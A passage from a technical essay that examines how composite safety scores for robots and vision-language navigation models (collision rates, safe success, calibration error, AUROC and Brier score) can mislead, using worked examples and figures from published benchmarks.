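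Ranking the robots on each component limits the effect of extreme values because it ignores how far apart the robots are. A robot loses one place whether it has one more collision than its rival in 1,000 episodes or 300 more. C and D leave A and B tied under this method, since A and B each have one first place and one second. A robot that falls between A and B on one component can break the tie. If a third robot has an SR of 0.75 and a CR of 0.20, B drops to third on success and A wins. If the third robot has an SR of 0.60 and a CR of 0.07, A drops to third on collisions and B wins.

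The same problem with ranks arises in voting. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible pattern of votes. One of those conditions is that a third candidate should not affect the order of two others. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats each measure as a voter and each model as a candidate, and looks for restrictions on the pattern of votes that would allow a consistent combined ranking. Benchmark designers would have to show that their results fit such a restriction before relying on it.

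Dividing by a baseline, such as an older robot, assumes that proportional improvements are what matter. Its effect depends on the kind of average. Take the ratios of SR and of the collision-free rate, 1 − CR, and average them in the ordinary way. With C as the baseline, A leads by 2.51 to 2.30. With D as the baseline, B leads by 1.707 to 1.705. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, on summarising computer performance tests, explains that the choice of baseline can change the ranking under arithmetic and harmonic means but cancels out of the geometric mean. For two components, the geometric mean is

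√[(SR / SR₀) · ((1 − CR) / (1 − CR₀))] = √[SR · (1 − CR)] / √[SR₀ · (1 − CR₀)].

The denominator on the right is the same for every robot, so A leads by 3.5% whatever the baseline. But the result still depends on how the team expresses collisions. If the team uses CR₀ / CR, the factor by which collisions have fallen, B leads by 48% with any baseline, and a robot without collisions has no finite score. The baseline also cancels only if it is the same for every robot, so it does not cancel if the team divides each robot's results under shift by its own results in familiar conditions.

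### Taking a published safety score apart

*LaViPlan* uses min-max scaling to score driving models on unfamiliar road hazards. Each model takes an image of a road and draws the path the car should take, and the score compares that path with boxes around the obstacles. The score combines the fail rate F (the share of paths that touch at least one box), the collision count C (the average number of boxes a path touches) and the penetration length P (the average length of path inside the boxes). The paper gives scores under four sets of weights.

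| Weighting | Baseline, without driving training | Supervised training only | LaViPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Safety-focused | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Performance-focused | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The baseline comes last in every row, which the paper takes as confirmation that it has limited ability to handle unfamiliar scenes safely. The paper doesn't report the raw F, C and P for these models, but the scores contain enough information to recover the scaled values. The derivation that follows is not in the paper. Let f, c and p be a model's scaled values on the three measures, where 1 is the best in the comparison and 0 the worst. The published weights give

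balanced = 0.4f + 0.3c + 0.3p

safety-focused = 0.3f + 0.2c + 0.5p

performance-focused = 0.5f + 0.3c + 0.2p

equal = 0.33f + 0.33c + 0.34p.

Subtracting the third line from the first gives 0.1 · (p − f). For the baseline, that difference is 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so f exceeds p by 1. Both lie between 0 and 1, so f must be 1 and p must be 0. The equation for the balanced score then becomes 0.40 = 0.40 + 0.3c, so c is 0. These values also reproduce the other two scores, 0.30 and 0.33.

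For LaViPlan the same subtraction gives 0.08, so p = f + 0.8. Putting this into the first two equations gives

0.7f + 0.3c = 0.40 and 0.8f + 0.2c = 0.33,

and therefore f ≈ 0.19, c ≈ 0.89 and p ≈ 0.99. The published scores have only two decimals, so these values are approximate. A slightly different set, with f = 0.16, c = 0.92 and p = 1, matches all four scores after rounding. Rounding leaves f somewhere between about 0.11 and 0.21.

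The same method works for two other versions of LaViPlan, trained on different mixes of easy and hard examples, which appear in a later table.

| Model | Fail rate (f) | Boxes touched (c) | Length inside boxes (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Supervised training only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| LaViPlan, 9:1 mix | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| LaViPlan, 7:3 mix (main version) | 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
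| LaViPlan, 6:4 mix | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The model that ranked last in the main comparison under all four weightings had the smallest share of paths touching an obstacle. It also had the highest average number of boxes touched and the longest average overlap. Its paths therefore touched obstacles less often but crossed more of them when they did. For example, if 30 paths in 100 touch five boxes each, the average is 1.5 boxes per path, but if 50 in 100 touch two each, the average is 1.0.

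The baseline's low fail rate may not reflect any skill. It is a general vision-language model, and on a separate set of roadwork images its paths ended about 102% to 105% of the image size away from the recorded endpoint. Supervised training cut that error to between 4% and 7%. A model that draws such implausible paths can avoid obstacles because its path isn't on the road, and pass through several of them when it is. The paper's overall ranking may be right, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell that one of the three measures favored the baseline. The scores also don't show how large the difference was, because f = 1 means only that a system had the lowest fail rate in the comparison, whether by one percentage point or forty.

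The derivation assumes that the calculation followed the printed formula and weights. If the code had mistakenly rewarded a high fail rate, the same scores would mean that the baseline touched obstacles most often. The derivation also assumes that all five rows were scaled against the same set of models. The scores support this, because min-max scaling always gives some model a 0 on each measure, and the 6:4 version has a 0 on fail rate while none of the three models in the main table does.

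That version therefore affects scores in a table where it doesn't appear. Suppose the scaling had covered only the three models in the main table. LaViPlan would have the worst fail rate of the three, so its f would fall to 0. Under the performance-focused weights, the other two measures make up half the total, so its score could not exceed 0.50. It would fall from 0.56 to an estimated 0.48, while the baseline would stay at 0.50. LaViPlan would drop from joint first to last under these weights but remain first under the other three weightings. The claim that the baseline scores lowest under every weighting depends on models that the main table leaves out.

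### Fixed limits

The main remedy is to choose the limits before testing and publish them. Edalatpanah proves that when the limits and weights are fixed, adding or removing options doesn't change the scores of the others. Evaluators can then add new results to an old leaderboard without changing its existing scores, and anyone with the raw rates can check a score.

A team still has to choose the limits, and its choice can decide which system scores higher. Suppose it scales success from 0.50 to 1.00 and collisions from 0 to 0.10. B then scores 0.50 and A scores 0.30. If the upper limit for collisions is 0.50 instead, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.66. The limits determine how much extra success offsets a given increase in collisions, as the ranges do under min-max scaling, but they are known in advance and don't change when a system is added or removed.

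Many scores also cap values that fall outside the limits, which hides differences beyond them. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026), a ranking method with preset limits, keeps the original order when an option worse than all the others is added. But in one of its examples, capping every criterion at 80 moves an option with values of 80, 72, 99 and 90 up to first place. Another option drops to third because its 105 on one criterion now counts as 80.

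A badly placed cap can remove a component from the score. The BARN benchmark for robot navigation, as *CeDR-Nav* (2026) describes it, gives a robot zero unless it reaches the goal without a collision. For a successful run, the score is the best possible time divided by the actual time, but any actual time below twice the best possible is counted as twice the best possible. The new method finished 86.33% of its runs and scored 0.4313, and its closest rival finished 84.00% and scored 0.4200. Both averaged about 0.5 per successful run, which is the maximum, so the scores gave almost no information about speed.

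Limits can also take the form of steps. The robot simulator *TongSIM* (2025) gives a safety score of 1.0 for no collisions, 0.5 for one to three and 0 for more than three. The first and fourth collisions each lower the score by 0.5, while the second and third don't change it. A designer might defend this for light bumps against furniture, but hardly for collisions with people.

Distribution shift makes limits harder to choose, because results can move far outside the range seen in familiar conditions. In the crowd-navigation test by Li and colleagues, the robot collided in about 2% of episodes when pedestrians behaved as in training and in 13% to 24% when they didn't. An upper limit of 10% would seem high enough in the familiar condition, but with capping, all three unfamiliar conditions would score zero. A team can avoid this by setting the limits wide enough for the worst conditions it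 plans to test, or by leaving the scores uncapped so they can fall below zero. If a team applies min-max separately to each condition, the robot with the fewest collisions always gets a 1, even if its own collision rate has risen tenfold.

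## What does a low collision rate mean if the robot fails or barely moves?

A robot can have a low collision rate because it avoids obstacles well or because it rarely goes near any. Normalising or weighting the rate can't separate these cases, since both only rescale it. Its meaning depends on what the testers divide the number of collisions by, which contacts they count as collisions, and whether an episode continues after one.

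### Collisions per episode, step, metre or completed task

Suppose two robots each attempt 100 deliveries. One usually stays near its starting point until time runs out, while the other usually reaches its destination.

| | Timid | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deliveries | 10 | 80 |
| Distance travelled | 500 m | 5,000 m |
| Timesteps | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Collisions | 5 | 15 |
| Collisions per 100 episodes | 5 | 15 |
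| Collisions per 1,000 timesteps | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Collisions per kilometre | 10 | 3 |
| Collisions per 100 completed deliveries | 50 | 19 |

The timid robot has a third as many collisions per episode as the busy robot, and a sixth as many per timestep because the time it spends waiting adds to the timestep count. Per kilometre, it has more than three times as many. To complete 800 deliveries, a company would have to send the timid robot out 8,000 times and could expect about 400 collisions, compared with 150 for the busy robot.

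The choice of denominator also affects published comparisons. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used vision-language models to steer a delivery agent through a simulated city with pedestrians and traffic. One experiment compared a small model that had only been given instructions with a version trained to imitate an expert planner. The instruction-only model reached its destination in 25% of episodes and the imitation-trained model in 87.5%. Imitation training cut collisions by 42% per episode (from 9.16 to 5.28) but by 62% per 100 metres of progress (from 17.8 to 6.7). The per-episode figure understates the improvement because the instruction-only model got only about two thirds as far along its routes as the imitation-trained one.

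*IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven vision-language models in 24 simulated warehouses with moving workers and forklifts, on four routes in each. It counts a forward step as a collision if the agent moves less than 95% of the commanded distance. The collision rate (CR) is the share of a run's forward steps that are collisions, averaged over runs, and a run with no forward steps gets a CR of zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest CR of the models, 3.79%, but reached only 21% of its goals. A conventional route planner with an overhead view of the warehouse reached all of its goals with a CR of 5.55%, so a ranking by CR alone would put it behind GPT-5.6-Sol.

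A failed run can have a low CR even if the robot wasn't cautious. In one warehouse, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash had a CR of 1.77% and completed none of the four routes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed two with a CR of 0.96%. On one of those routes, Gemini drove into the wrong aisle with few collisions and finished 18 metres from its goal. Four routes are too few to rank the models, and Gemini succeeded more often across all the warehouses.

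The effect of barely moving is clearer in the same study's warning rate, the share of camera frames with an obstacle too close ahead. When the researchers removed Gemini's record of its recent steps, its success rate fell from 59% to 9% and its warning rate from 13.6% to 9.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower warning rate to less forward movement rather than safer behaviour. CR, which excludes turns and stops from its denominator, rose from 4.85% to 7.40%.

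### Severity and fault

Most collision rates give a light touch and a serious crash the same weight. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tests agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, and counts a contact whenever the edge of the walkable area cuts a commanded move short. The simulator records no force, speed or damage, so brushing a sofa counts the same as walking into a glass door.

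The detection method can matter even more. Some programs infer a collision only when the agent fails to move at all. In this simulator, agents normally slide along a wall after touching it, so that method missed contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes where it occurred. For the agent ETP-R1, the method detected contact in 6.4% of successful runs, but contact actually occurred in 41.7%.

A robot that stands still avoids collisions only if other people and vehicles avoid it, and when they don't, fault is harder to settle. Some driving benchmarks, such as nuPlan, penalise only collisions that the tested vehicle caused. Xu and colleagues don't assign fault, but they separate "active" collisions, which happen while the agent carries out an action, from "passive" ones, which happen while it is still deciding what to do. They ran eight models on the same 36 difficult routes in two modes. There were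 3.3 collisions per episode when the city paused during each decision, and 40.7, including 34.3 passive ones, when it kept moving. Sustained contact can count as several collisions, so these were not all separate impacts.

Excluding passive collisions because the pedestrian walked into the robot would reverse one of the study's findings. When the models spent more time reasoning, active collisions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, but passive ones rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Counting only active collisions would make slower reasoning look safer, although the delay left the agent standing in people's way. It would be more reasonable to exclude a passive collision if the robot was waiting at a kerb and someone backed into it. Reporting both counts lets readers see how much the result depends on which collisions are included.

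### The gap between two rates and safe success

Even with a clear definition of a collision, SR and CR don't show how often a robot finishes its task without one. Safe success is SR minus the share of episodes with both a success and a collision. That overlap can be no larger than CR, and safe success can be no larger than SR or than the share of episodes without a collision. So

max(0, SR − CR) ≤ safe success ≤ min(SR, 1 − CR).

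The bold robot from the earlier example had an SR of 0.80 and a CR of 0.12, so its safe success lies between 0.68 and 0.80. Over 1,000 episodes, the two extremes look like this.

| Outcome | All collisions in failed episodes | All collisions in successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Success without collision | 800 | 680 |
| Success with collision | 0 | 120 |
| Failure with collision | 120 | 0 |
| Failure without collision | 80 | 200 |

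With the same calibration error, S is identical in both columns. Because SR + (1 − CR) equals 1 + (SR − CR), an equal-weight sum of success and collisions ranks robots by the lower bound when SR is at least CR, which assumes that every collision happened in an otherwise successful run.

Pham and colleagues measured the overlap directly by running six published agents on 1,839 episodes in buildings that the agents had not seen in training. An agent succeeded if it stopped within three metres of its goal. Their "clean success", a success without any contact, is the same as safe success here. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

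| Agent | Success rate | Successes that included contact | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% |

OmniNav has the highest success rate but drops to fourth on clean success. A collision rate per step would not have shown this drop, since OmniNav and ETPNav both made contact in 4.9% of their steps. In a typical run that succeeded despite contact, the first contact came 32% to 46% of the way through, depending on the agent, so the collisions were not limited to the end of the route.

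The middle column is also incomplete because it leaves out failed runs, which contained 58% to 99% of all steps with contact, depending on the agent.

### What happens after a collision

The success rate can change depending on whether a collision ends the episode, even if the robot moves the same way. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. The pillars had a radius of 3 cm in training and up to 5.5 cm in the tests. The arm could pass through a pillar and still reach its goal, although each step inside one reduced its reward during training.

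Hao repeated the training 30 times for each version of the reward and tested each resulting arm on 50 goals. Without a reward for keeping its distance, the arm reached the goal in about 99% of episodes. This rate could not fall as the pillars grew, because the arm couldn't sense them and followed the same paths whatever their size. But collisions rose from 6.5% of episodes at the training size to 90.4% at the largest, and safe success (reaching the goal without a collision) fell from 92.5% to 9.5%. Even at the largest size, the average of SR and 1 − CR was still about 0.54. If each episode had ended at the first contact, the reported success rate would have been 9.5% and the average about 0.10.

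Adding a penalty for coming within 8 cm of a pillar kept safe success at 89% or more at every size. Hao let episodes continue after contact because, in early trials where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without this penalty ended up colliding every time.

Ending the episode removes the overlap between success and collision, so SR then equals safe success, as in the crowd-navigation test. But it creates a different problem in a sum. With TR again standing for the share of timeouts,

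SR + (1 − CR) = 2 · SR + TR.

A timeout therefore adds half as much to the sum as a success. A robot that times out in every episode ties with one that reaches its goal half the time and crashes the other half, which partly explains the motionless robot's high score earlier. A developer can also raise the sum by making a robot stop more readily, as long as this prevents more crashes than successes. For example, turning 50 crashes and 40 successes per 1,000 episodes into timeouts raises the sum by 0.01. Many operators would accept that trade for a robot that usually succeeds, but the sum rises just as much for one that rarely does.

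One published composite gives similar credit to a system that rarely completes its task. *RoboPhys-3D* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four video models that predict how a robot arm will carry out a task. Software converts each predicted video into arm movements, and a simulator replays them and counts unintended collisions. CogVideoX had the best collision safety of the four, 0.965 out of 1, but only 16.5% of the task success obtained from reference recordings. Cosmos 3 had almost the same collision safety, 0.946, and 86% of the reference success.

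Wang and colleagues attribute CogVideoX's result to "conservative behavior". The model also had the lowest motion-quality score, which would be consistent with an arm that moves little, but that score combines the amount of motion with its smoothness. The benchmark's task-level score weights collision safety, task success and instruction following equally. Collision safety made up 59% of CogVideoX's total and 39% of Cosmos 3's.

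In some tests, only certain collisions end the episode. In the simulated city of *RT-SAFE*, hitting a vehicle ends the episode, while most other active contacts carry a six-second time penalty. When the city kept moving while the agent made decisions, total collisions rose twelvefold, but episodes ending in a vehicle collision fell from 25 to 17 out of 288. No episode failed for any other reason, so the success rate rose from 91.3% to 94.1%. Safe success, which also requires no traffic violations and no contact with hazards such as oil, fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

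A collision can also stop a robot without ending the episode. When Pham and colleagues turned off sliding, so that an agent touching a wall had to turn before it could move on, OmniNav's success rate fell from 67.5% to 31.4%. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results for this task, only three state whether they allowed sliding.

They then added a guard, software that blocks forward moves likely to cause contact and turns the agent towards a clearer path. OmniNav's results with sliding off depend heavily on the measure used.

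| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with contact, per episode | 18.7 | 7.1 |
| Separate contacts, per episode | 3.36 | 6.27 |
| Successes that included contact | 48% | 56% |
| Success rate | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| Clean success | 16.2% | 27.0% |

Steps with contact fell by 62%, but separate contacts rose by 87%, partly because the guard broke long pushes against a wall into several short touches. Clean success rose, but so did the share of successes with contact, because many runs that used to get stuck now reached the goal after touching something. On balance the guard helped, but someone who saw only the second and third rows would conclude that it hurt.

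### Failures that safe success treats alike

Safe success gives a robot no credit for standing still or for crashing on the way to the goal. But it counts a harmless timeout and a serious crash as the same failure. For example, it would rank the bold robot above the cautious one. The cautious robot had an SR of 0.60 and a CR of 0.02, so its safe success can't exceed 0.60, while the bold robot's is at least 0.68. The bold robot's collision rate is six times as high, but a collision lowers its score only if the run would otherwise have been a safe success.

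Hao's results at the training size show the same weakness. Safe success was 94.3% with the penalty for closeness and 92.5% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. With the penalty, almost all failures were timeouts, while without it most were collisions with pillars. The closest distance to the pillars averaged 48 mm with the penalty and 10 mm without it. When the radius grew by 5 mm, safe success stayed at 94.3% with the penalty but fell to 69.3% without it. Clearance at the training size was a better warning of this drop than safe success.

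Safe success also fails to distinguish between systems when almost every episode includes a violation. In the simulated city, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 20.9 collisions per episode and Grok 4.6 averaged 59.5, but neither had any safe successes in 108 episodes. A team can keep much of this information by reporting all four combinations of success and collision, as in the table for the bold robot, along with the number and severity of collisions.

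### Episodes that nobody can judge

These measures all require testers to know whether each episode included a collision, but sometimes they can't tell because a person blocked the camera or a contact sensor stopped recording. Suppose testers find collisions in 60 of 1,000 episodes and can't judge another 40. CR is 6.25% if they drop the unresolved episodes, 6% if they count them as safe and 10% if they count them as collisions. Dropping them is reasonable only if they resemble the rest. If crowds are what block the camera, the unresolved episodes probably contain more collisions than average, and a shift towards busier scenes would leave more episodes unresolved. Safe success has the same problem, because testers can't tell whether an unresolved episode that reached its goal did so without a collision.

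Evaluation software often handles such cases by default. In the warehouse benchmark, the warning rate excludes frames with unreadable depth data, and a run with no readable frames gets a warning rate of zero, the best possible value. Missing runs also affected the success rates. GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna each completed 17 routes, but Terra's success rate was 18.48% and Luna's was 17.71%. Terra had no recorded runs in one warehouse, so its denominator was 92 instead of 96. Luna attempted all four routes there and failed.

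## Why can calibration error improve while the robot gets worse?

Calibration error measures the gap between a robot's confidence and its success rate, so it shrinks when either moves towards the other. Suppose a robot reports 60% confidence before every episode and succeeds in 90% of them. If unfamiliar conditions cut its success rate to 60%, it fails four times as often, but its confidence now matches its success rate. In the equally weighted three-part average S, the better calibration fully offsets the drop in success rate.

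### A robot that always reports the same confidence

If a robot reports the same confidence c before every episode, all the episodes belong in one bin, and

ECE = |SR − c|.

Leaving out collisions for the moment, the sum of the success and calibration terms is

SR + (1 − ECE) = 1 + c, if SR is at least c

SR + (1 − ECE) = 1 + c − 2 · (c − SR), if SR is below c.

While the success rate is above c, each point it loses also lowers calibration error by a point, so the sum stays the same. Below c, each point of lost success raises calibration error by a point, so the sum falls by two points.

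| Success rate | Always reports 0.6 | Always reports 0.9 | Always reports its true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The robots could make exactly the same movements and still get different composite scores. In familiar conditions, where both succeed at a rate of 0.9, the robot that reports 0.9 confidence scores higher than the one that reports 0.6. If a shift then cuts both success rates to 0.6, the robot that reports 0.6 scores higher. A team that measured robustness by the drop in score would conclude that the shift had no effect on that robot, although its failure rate had quadrupled from 0.1 to 0.4.

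With unequal weights, each point of success the robot loses changes S by w₃ − w₁ points while success is above c, and by −(w₁ + w₃) points below it. If calibration has more weight than success, S therefore rises as the robot gets worse, until success falls to c. For example, suppose the weights are 0.2 for success, 0.5 for collisions and 0.3 for calibration. If the robot that reports c = 0.6 falls from 90% to 60% success, and the new failures are timeouts rather than collisions, S rises by 0.03.

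The argument also holds when confidence varies, because it applies to each bin separately. If the reported confidence doesn't change, losing successes in an underconfident bin leaves the equal-weight sum unchanged until the bin's success rate falls to its average confidence. In an overconfident bin, each lost success counts twice in the sum.

### Underconfident and overconfident robots

Zollo and Zemel measured success and calibration for 22 combinations of robot model and task suite, with 500 simulated trials each, and their results show both effects. The suites were standard ones from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and other researchers had already tuned the models to them. The differences below are therefore between sets of tasks, not between familiar and shifted conditions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

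| Model and task suite | SR | ECE | SR + (1 − ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORA, Object | 0.960 | 0.210 | 1.750 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.894 | 0.099 | 1.795 |
| NORA, Goal | 0.880 | 0.065 | 1.815 |
| NORA, 10 | 0.674 | 0.184 | 1.490 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.880 | 0.060 | 1.820 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.828 | 0.088 | 1.740 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.758 | 0.151 | 1.607 |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 0.532 | 0.381 | 1.151 |

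NORA failed three times as often on the Goal tasks as on the Object tasks (12% against 4%), but the sum is higher for Goal. NORA must have been mostly underconfident on the Object tasks. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the failure rate of 0.04, and underconfidence accounts for the rest, at least 0.17. OpenVLA's results come close to the double counting. Between its Object tasks and the suite called 10, success falls by 0.348 and the sum falls by 0.669, nearly twice as much.

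Zollo and Zemel found that ECE tended to be lower where the robot failed less for OpenVLA and MolmoAct, but they found no clear trend for NORA or UniVLA. They suggest the models' designs may explain the difference. OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn to predict discrete steps along each dimension of movement, and the confidence score comes from the probabilities of those steps. NORA and UniVLA choose among compressed codes that a decoder turns into movements, so the probability of a code may have less to do with whether the task succeeds.

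ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, though an operator would. A robot that reports 60% confidence and succeeds 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.30, the same as one that reports 90% and succeeds 60% of the time. The first asks for help it doesn't need, while the second goes ahead and fails. Average confidence minus the success rate is −0.30 for the first and +0.30 for the second, although errors of opposite sign in different bins can cancel in that figure.

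Distribution shift can cause overconfidence or underconfidence. Overconfidence is more familiar: the robot succeeds less often, but its reported confidence stays the same. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) gives an example of the opposite. Its experiments altered what a robot sees at the start of a task and tested how clearly several uncertainty measures separated altered scenes from normal ones. The separation was generally clearer for changes that reduced success more, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79. But mild image noise raised the uncertainty without any observed loss of success. These measures are not probabilities of success, but a confidence value based on them would have become too low. If stronger noise then made the robot fail more often without lowering its confidence further, its calibration would improve.

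### Calibrated confidence that is no use

A calibration error of zero doesn't mean that a robot's confidence is useful. Suppose robots X and Y each attempt 100 episodes and succeed in 62.

- X reports 0.9 on 60 episodes, of which 54 succeed, and 0.2 on the other 40, of which 8 succeed.
- Y reports 0.62 on every episode.

Both robots are perfectly calibrated. If their collisions are also equal, they have the same S. Suppose each robot hands an episode over to a person when its confidence is below 0.5. X attempts 60 episodes and fails in 6. Y never hands over, so it attempts all 100 and fails in 38. X would have succeeded in 8 of the 40 episodes it hands over, but most operators would accept that to avoid 32 failures.

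The robots differ in discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successful episodes from failed ones. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level. X has an AUROC of 0.86 and Y has 0.50.

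AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so the curve behind it ignores calibration, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out. For example, a third robot, Z, succeeds and fails in the same episodes as X, but reports 0.7 where X reports 0.9 and 0.6 where X reports 0.2.

| Robot | ECE | AUROC | Failures when it hands over below 0.5 |
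|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.86 | 6 |
| Y | 0 | 0.50 | 38 |
| Z | 0.28 | 0.86 | 38 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Z is no better than Y, because Z's confidence never falls that low. But a team with some labelled test episodes can raise the threshold to 0.65, or remap Z's two confidence values to 0.9 and 0.2, and Z then performs as well as X. Neither change would help Y, because its confidence doesn't indicate which episodes are likely to fail. S still ranks Y ahead of Z by 0.09.

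Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared ways to estimate confidence for the robot model π0.5. One method, which they call the success prior, always outputs the success rate from a set of calibration episodes. The results below are averages over three standard suites, measured halfway through each run.

| Method | ECE | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success prior | 0.017 | 0.500 |
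| Linear predictor trained on successes and failures | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD, an anomaly detector | 0.057 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf, their own method | 0.062 | 0.876 |

ECE ranks the constant success prior first and the most informative method last. It is also nearly the same for the anomaly detector and the linear predictor, though the linear predictor was much better at picking out failures. The test was easy for the success prior because the calibration and test episodes contained about the same share of successes. If a shift changed the success rate, the prior's ECE would grow by roughly the size of the change.

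ECE can also improve without much change in discrimination. Zollo and Zemel averaged OpenVLA's confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, while the robot still acted on the original wording. On the Spatial tasks, this cut ECE from 0.088 to 0.053. The Brier score, which also reflects discrimination, improved only from 0.150 to 0.145. In another experiment, averaging the robot's confidence over all the steps so far generally improved the Brier score and made ECE worse, because the average separated failures from successes better but remained far too high for the failures.

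Training a robot to have more informative confidence may change how it moves. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) trained OpenVLA to assign higher confidence to successful runs than to failed runs of the same task. OpenVLA's confidence comes from the same probabilities that determine its movements, so the training could alter both. On 100 test episodes, the AUROC rose from 0.45, slightly worse than chance, to 0.73. Success fell from 58% to an average of 55% over three repetitions of the training, but one repetition still had 58 successes, so the fall could be due to chance. Godwin also trained a small linear predictor on the model's internal state, which didn't affect the robot's movements. It reached an AUROC of 0.64, and the test was too small to establish that retraining the whole model worked better. The experiment measured discrimination, not calibration, but tuning a robot to raise a composite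 score carries the same risk.

### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, takes both calibration and discrimination into account. It is 0.118 for X, 0.236 for Y and 0.206 for Z, so it ranks the informative but badly calibrated robot above the calibrated but uninformative one. In 1973, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) recounts, Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

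Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome variance

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (confₖ − SRₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (SRₖ − SR)²

outcome variance = SR · (1 − SR)

Here each group k contains the nₖ episodes with the same confidence, confₖ, and SRₖ is their success rate. Reliability is a squared version of the gap that ECE measures, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution is high when episodes with different confidence have very different success rates. Outcome variance depends only on how often the robot succeeds.

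| Robot | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Z | 0.088 | 0.118 | 0.236 | 0.206 |

Resolution doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with more success or less. As *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, a predictor that is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution. Its reliability term and Brier score are both 1, the worst possible value.

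The outcome variance makes Brier scores hard to compare across shifts. A robot that always reports its true success rate gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it succeeds 90% of the time, 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.02 at 2%. If a shift cuts its success from 50% to 10%, its Brier score improves (falls) by 0.16 even though its confidence is no more informative than before.

The tests by Huang and colleagues on deliberately altered tasks include a case like this. They used a version of OpenVLA with ConfidenceVLA, their name for averaging confidence over reworded instructions. For confidence measured before the robot moved, the Brier score was 0.227 when the objects had changed and 0.023 when the task itself had changed. But the robot succeeded in 65.9% of episodes with changed objects and only 2.2% with changed tasks. The outcome variances, 0.225 and 0.022, account for almost the entire difference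 in Brier score. If S used one minus the Brier score in place of one minus ECE, the lower Brier score on changed tasks would offset almost a third of the loss from the lower success rate.

In the simulations in Hoessly (2025), *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, a model that knew each person's true probability of smoking had a typical Brier score of 0.168. A model that overstated everyone's probability of osteoporosis by ten percentage points scored better, at 0.064, because osteoporosis is much rarer than smoking. Hoessly recommends comparing Brier scores only on the same data.

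Testing two robots in the same rooms isn't enough to make their Brier scores comparable, because each robot produces its own outcomes. Two doctors who predict the same patients' illnesses, by contrast, are scored on the same outcomes. A robot that succeeds half the time has a higher outcome variance than one that almost always fails, so the worse robot can get the better Brier score. A Brier score is easier to interpret next to SR · (1 − SR), the score a robot would get by always reporting its actual success rate on the test.

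One of Zollo and Zemel's main results is that the Brier score, unlike ECE, rose roughly in step with the failure rate for all four families of models. This reference value partly explains that pattern. All 22 success rates were above 50%, and in that range outcome variance rises with each extra failure. Zollo and Zemel also tested how much trial-to-trial variation in confidence mattered by giving every trial in a suite the suite's average confidence. The Brier scores generally changed little.

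The published figures also allow a comparison with SR · (1 − SR), the Brier score from always predicting the actual success rate. The model's score was worse in all 22 combinations. NORA scored 0.090 against 0.038 on the Object tasks, and OpenVLA scored 0.398 against 0.249 on the suite called 10. The baseline has an advantage because nobody knows the success rate in advance, and several of the gaps are small enough to be chance. Still, the comparison means that before the first movement, calibration error outweighed any benefit from discrimination. A physical test by Huang and colleagues had a similar result, with a robot that folded a towel successfully in 24 of 48 attempts and had a Brier score of 0.271. Always predicting 50% would have scored 0.250.

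### Confidence in success and predicted collisions

A robot can be well calibrated about collisions and badly calibrated about success, or the reverse. One minus its confidence in success is its estimated probability of any failure, which differs from the probability of a collision because a robot can run out of time without colliding, or collide and still succeed.

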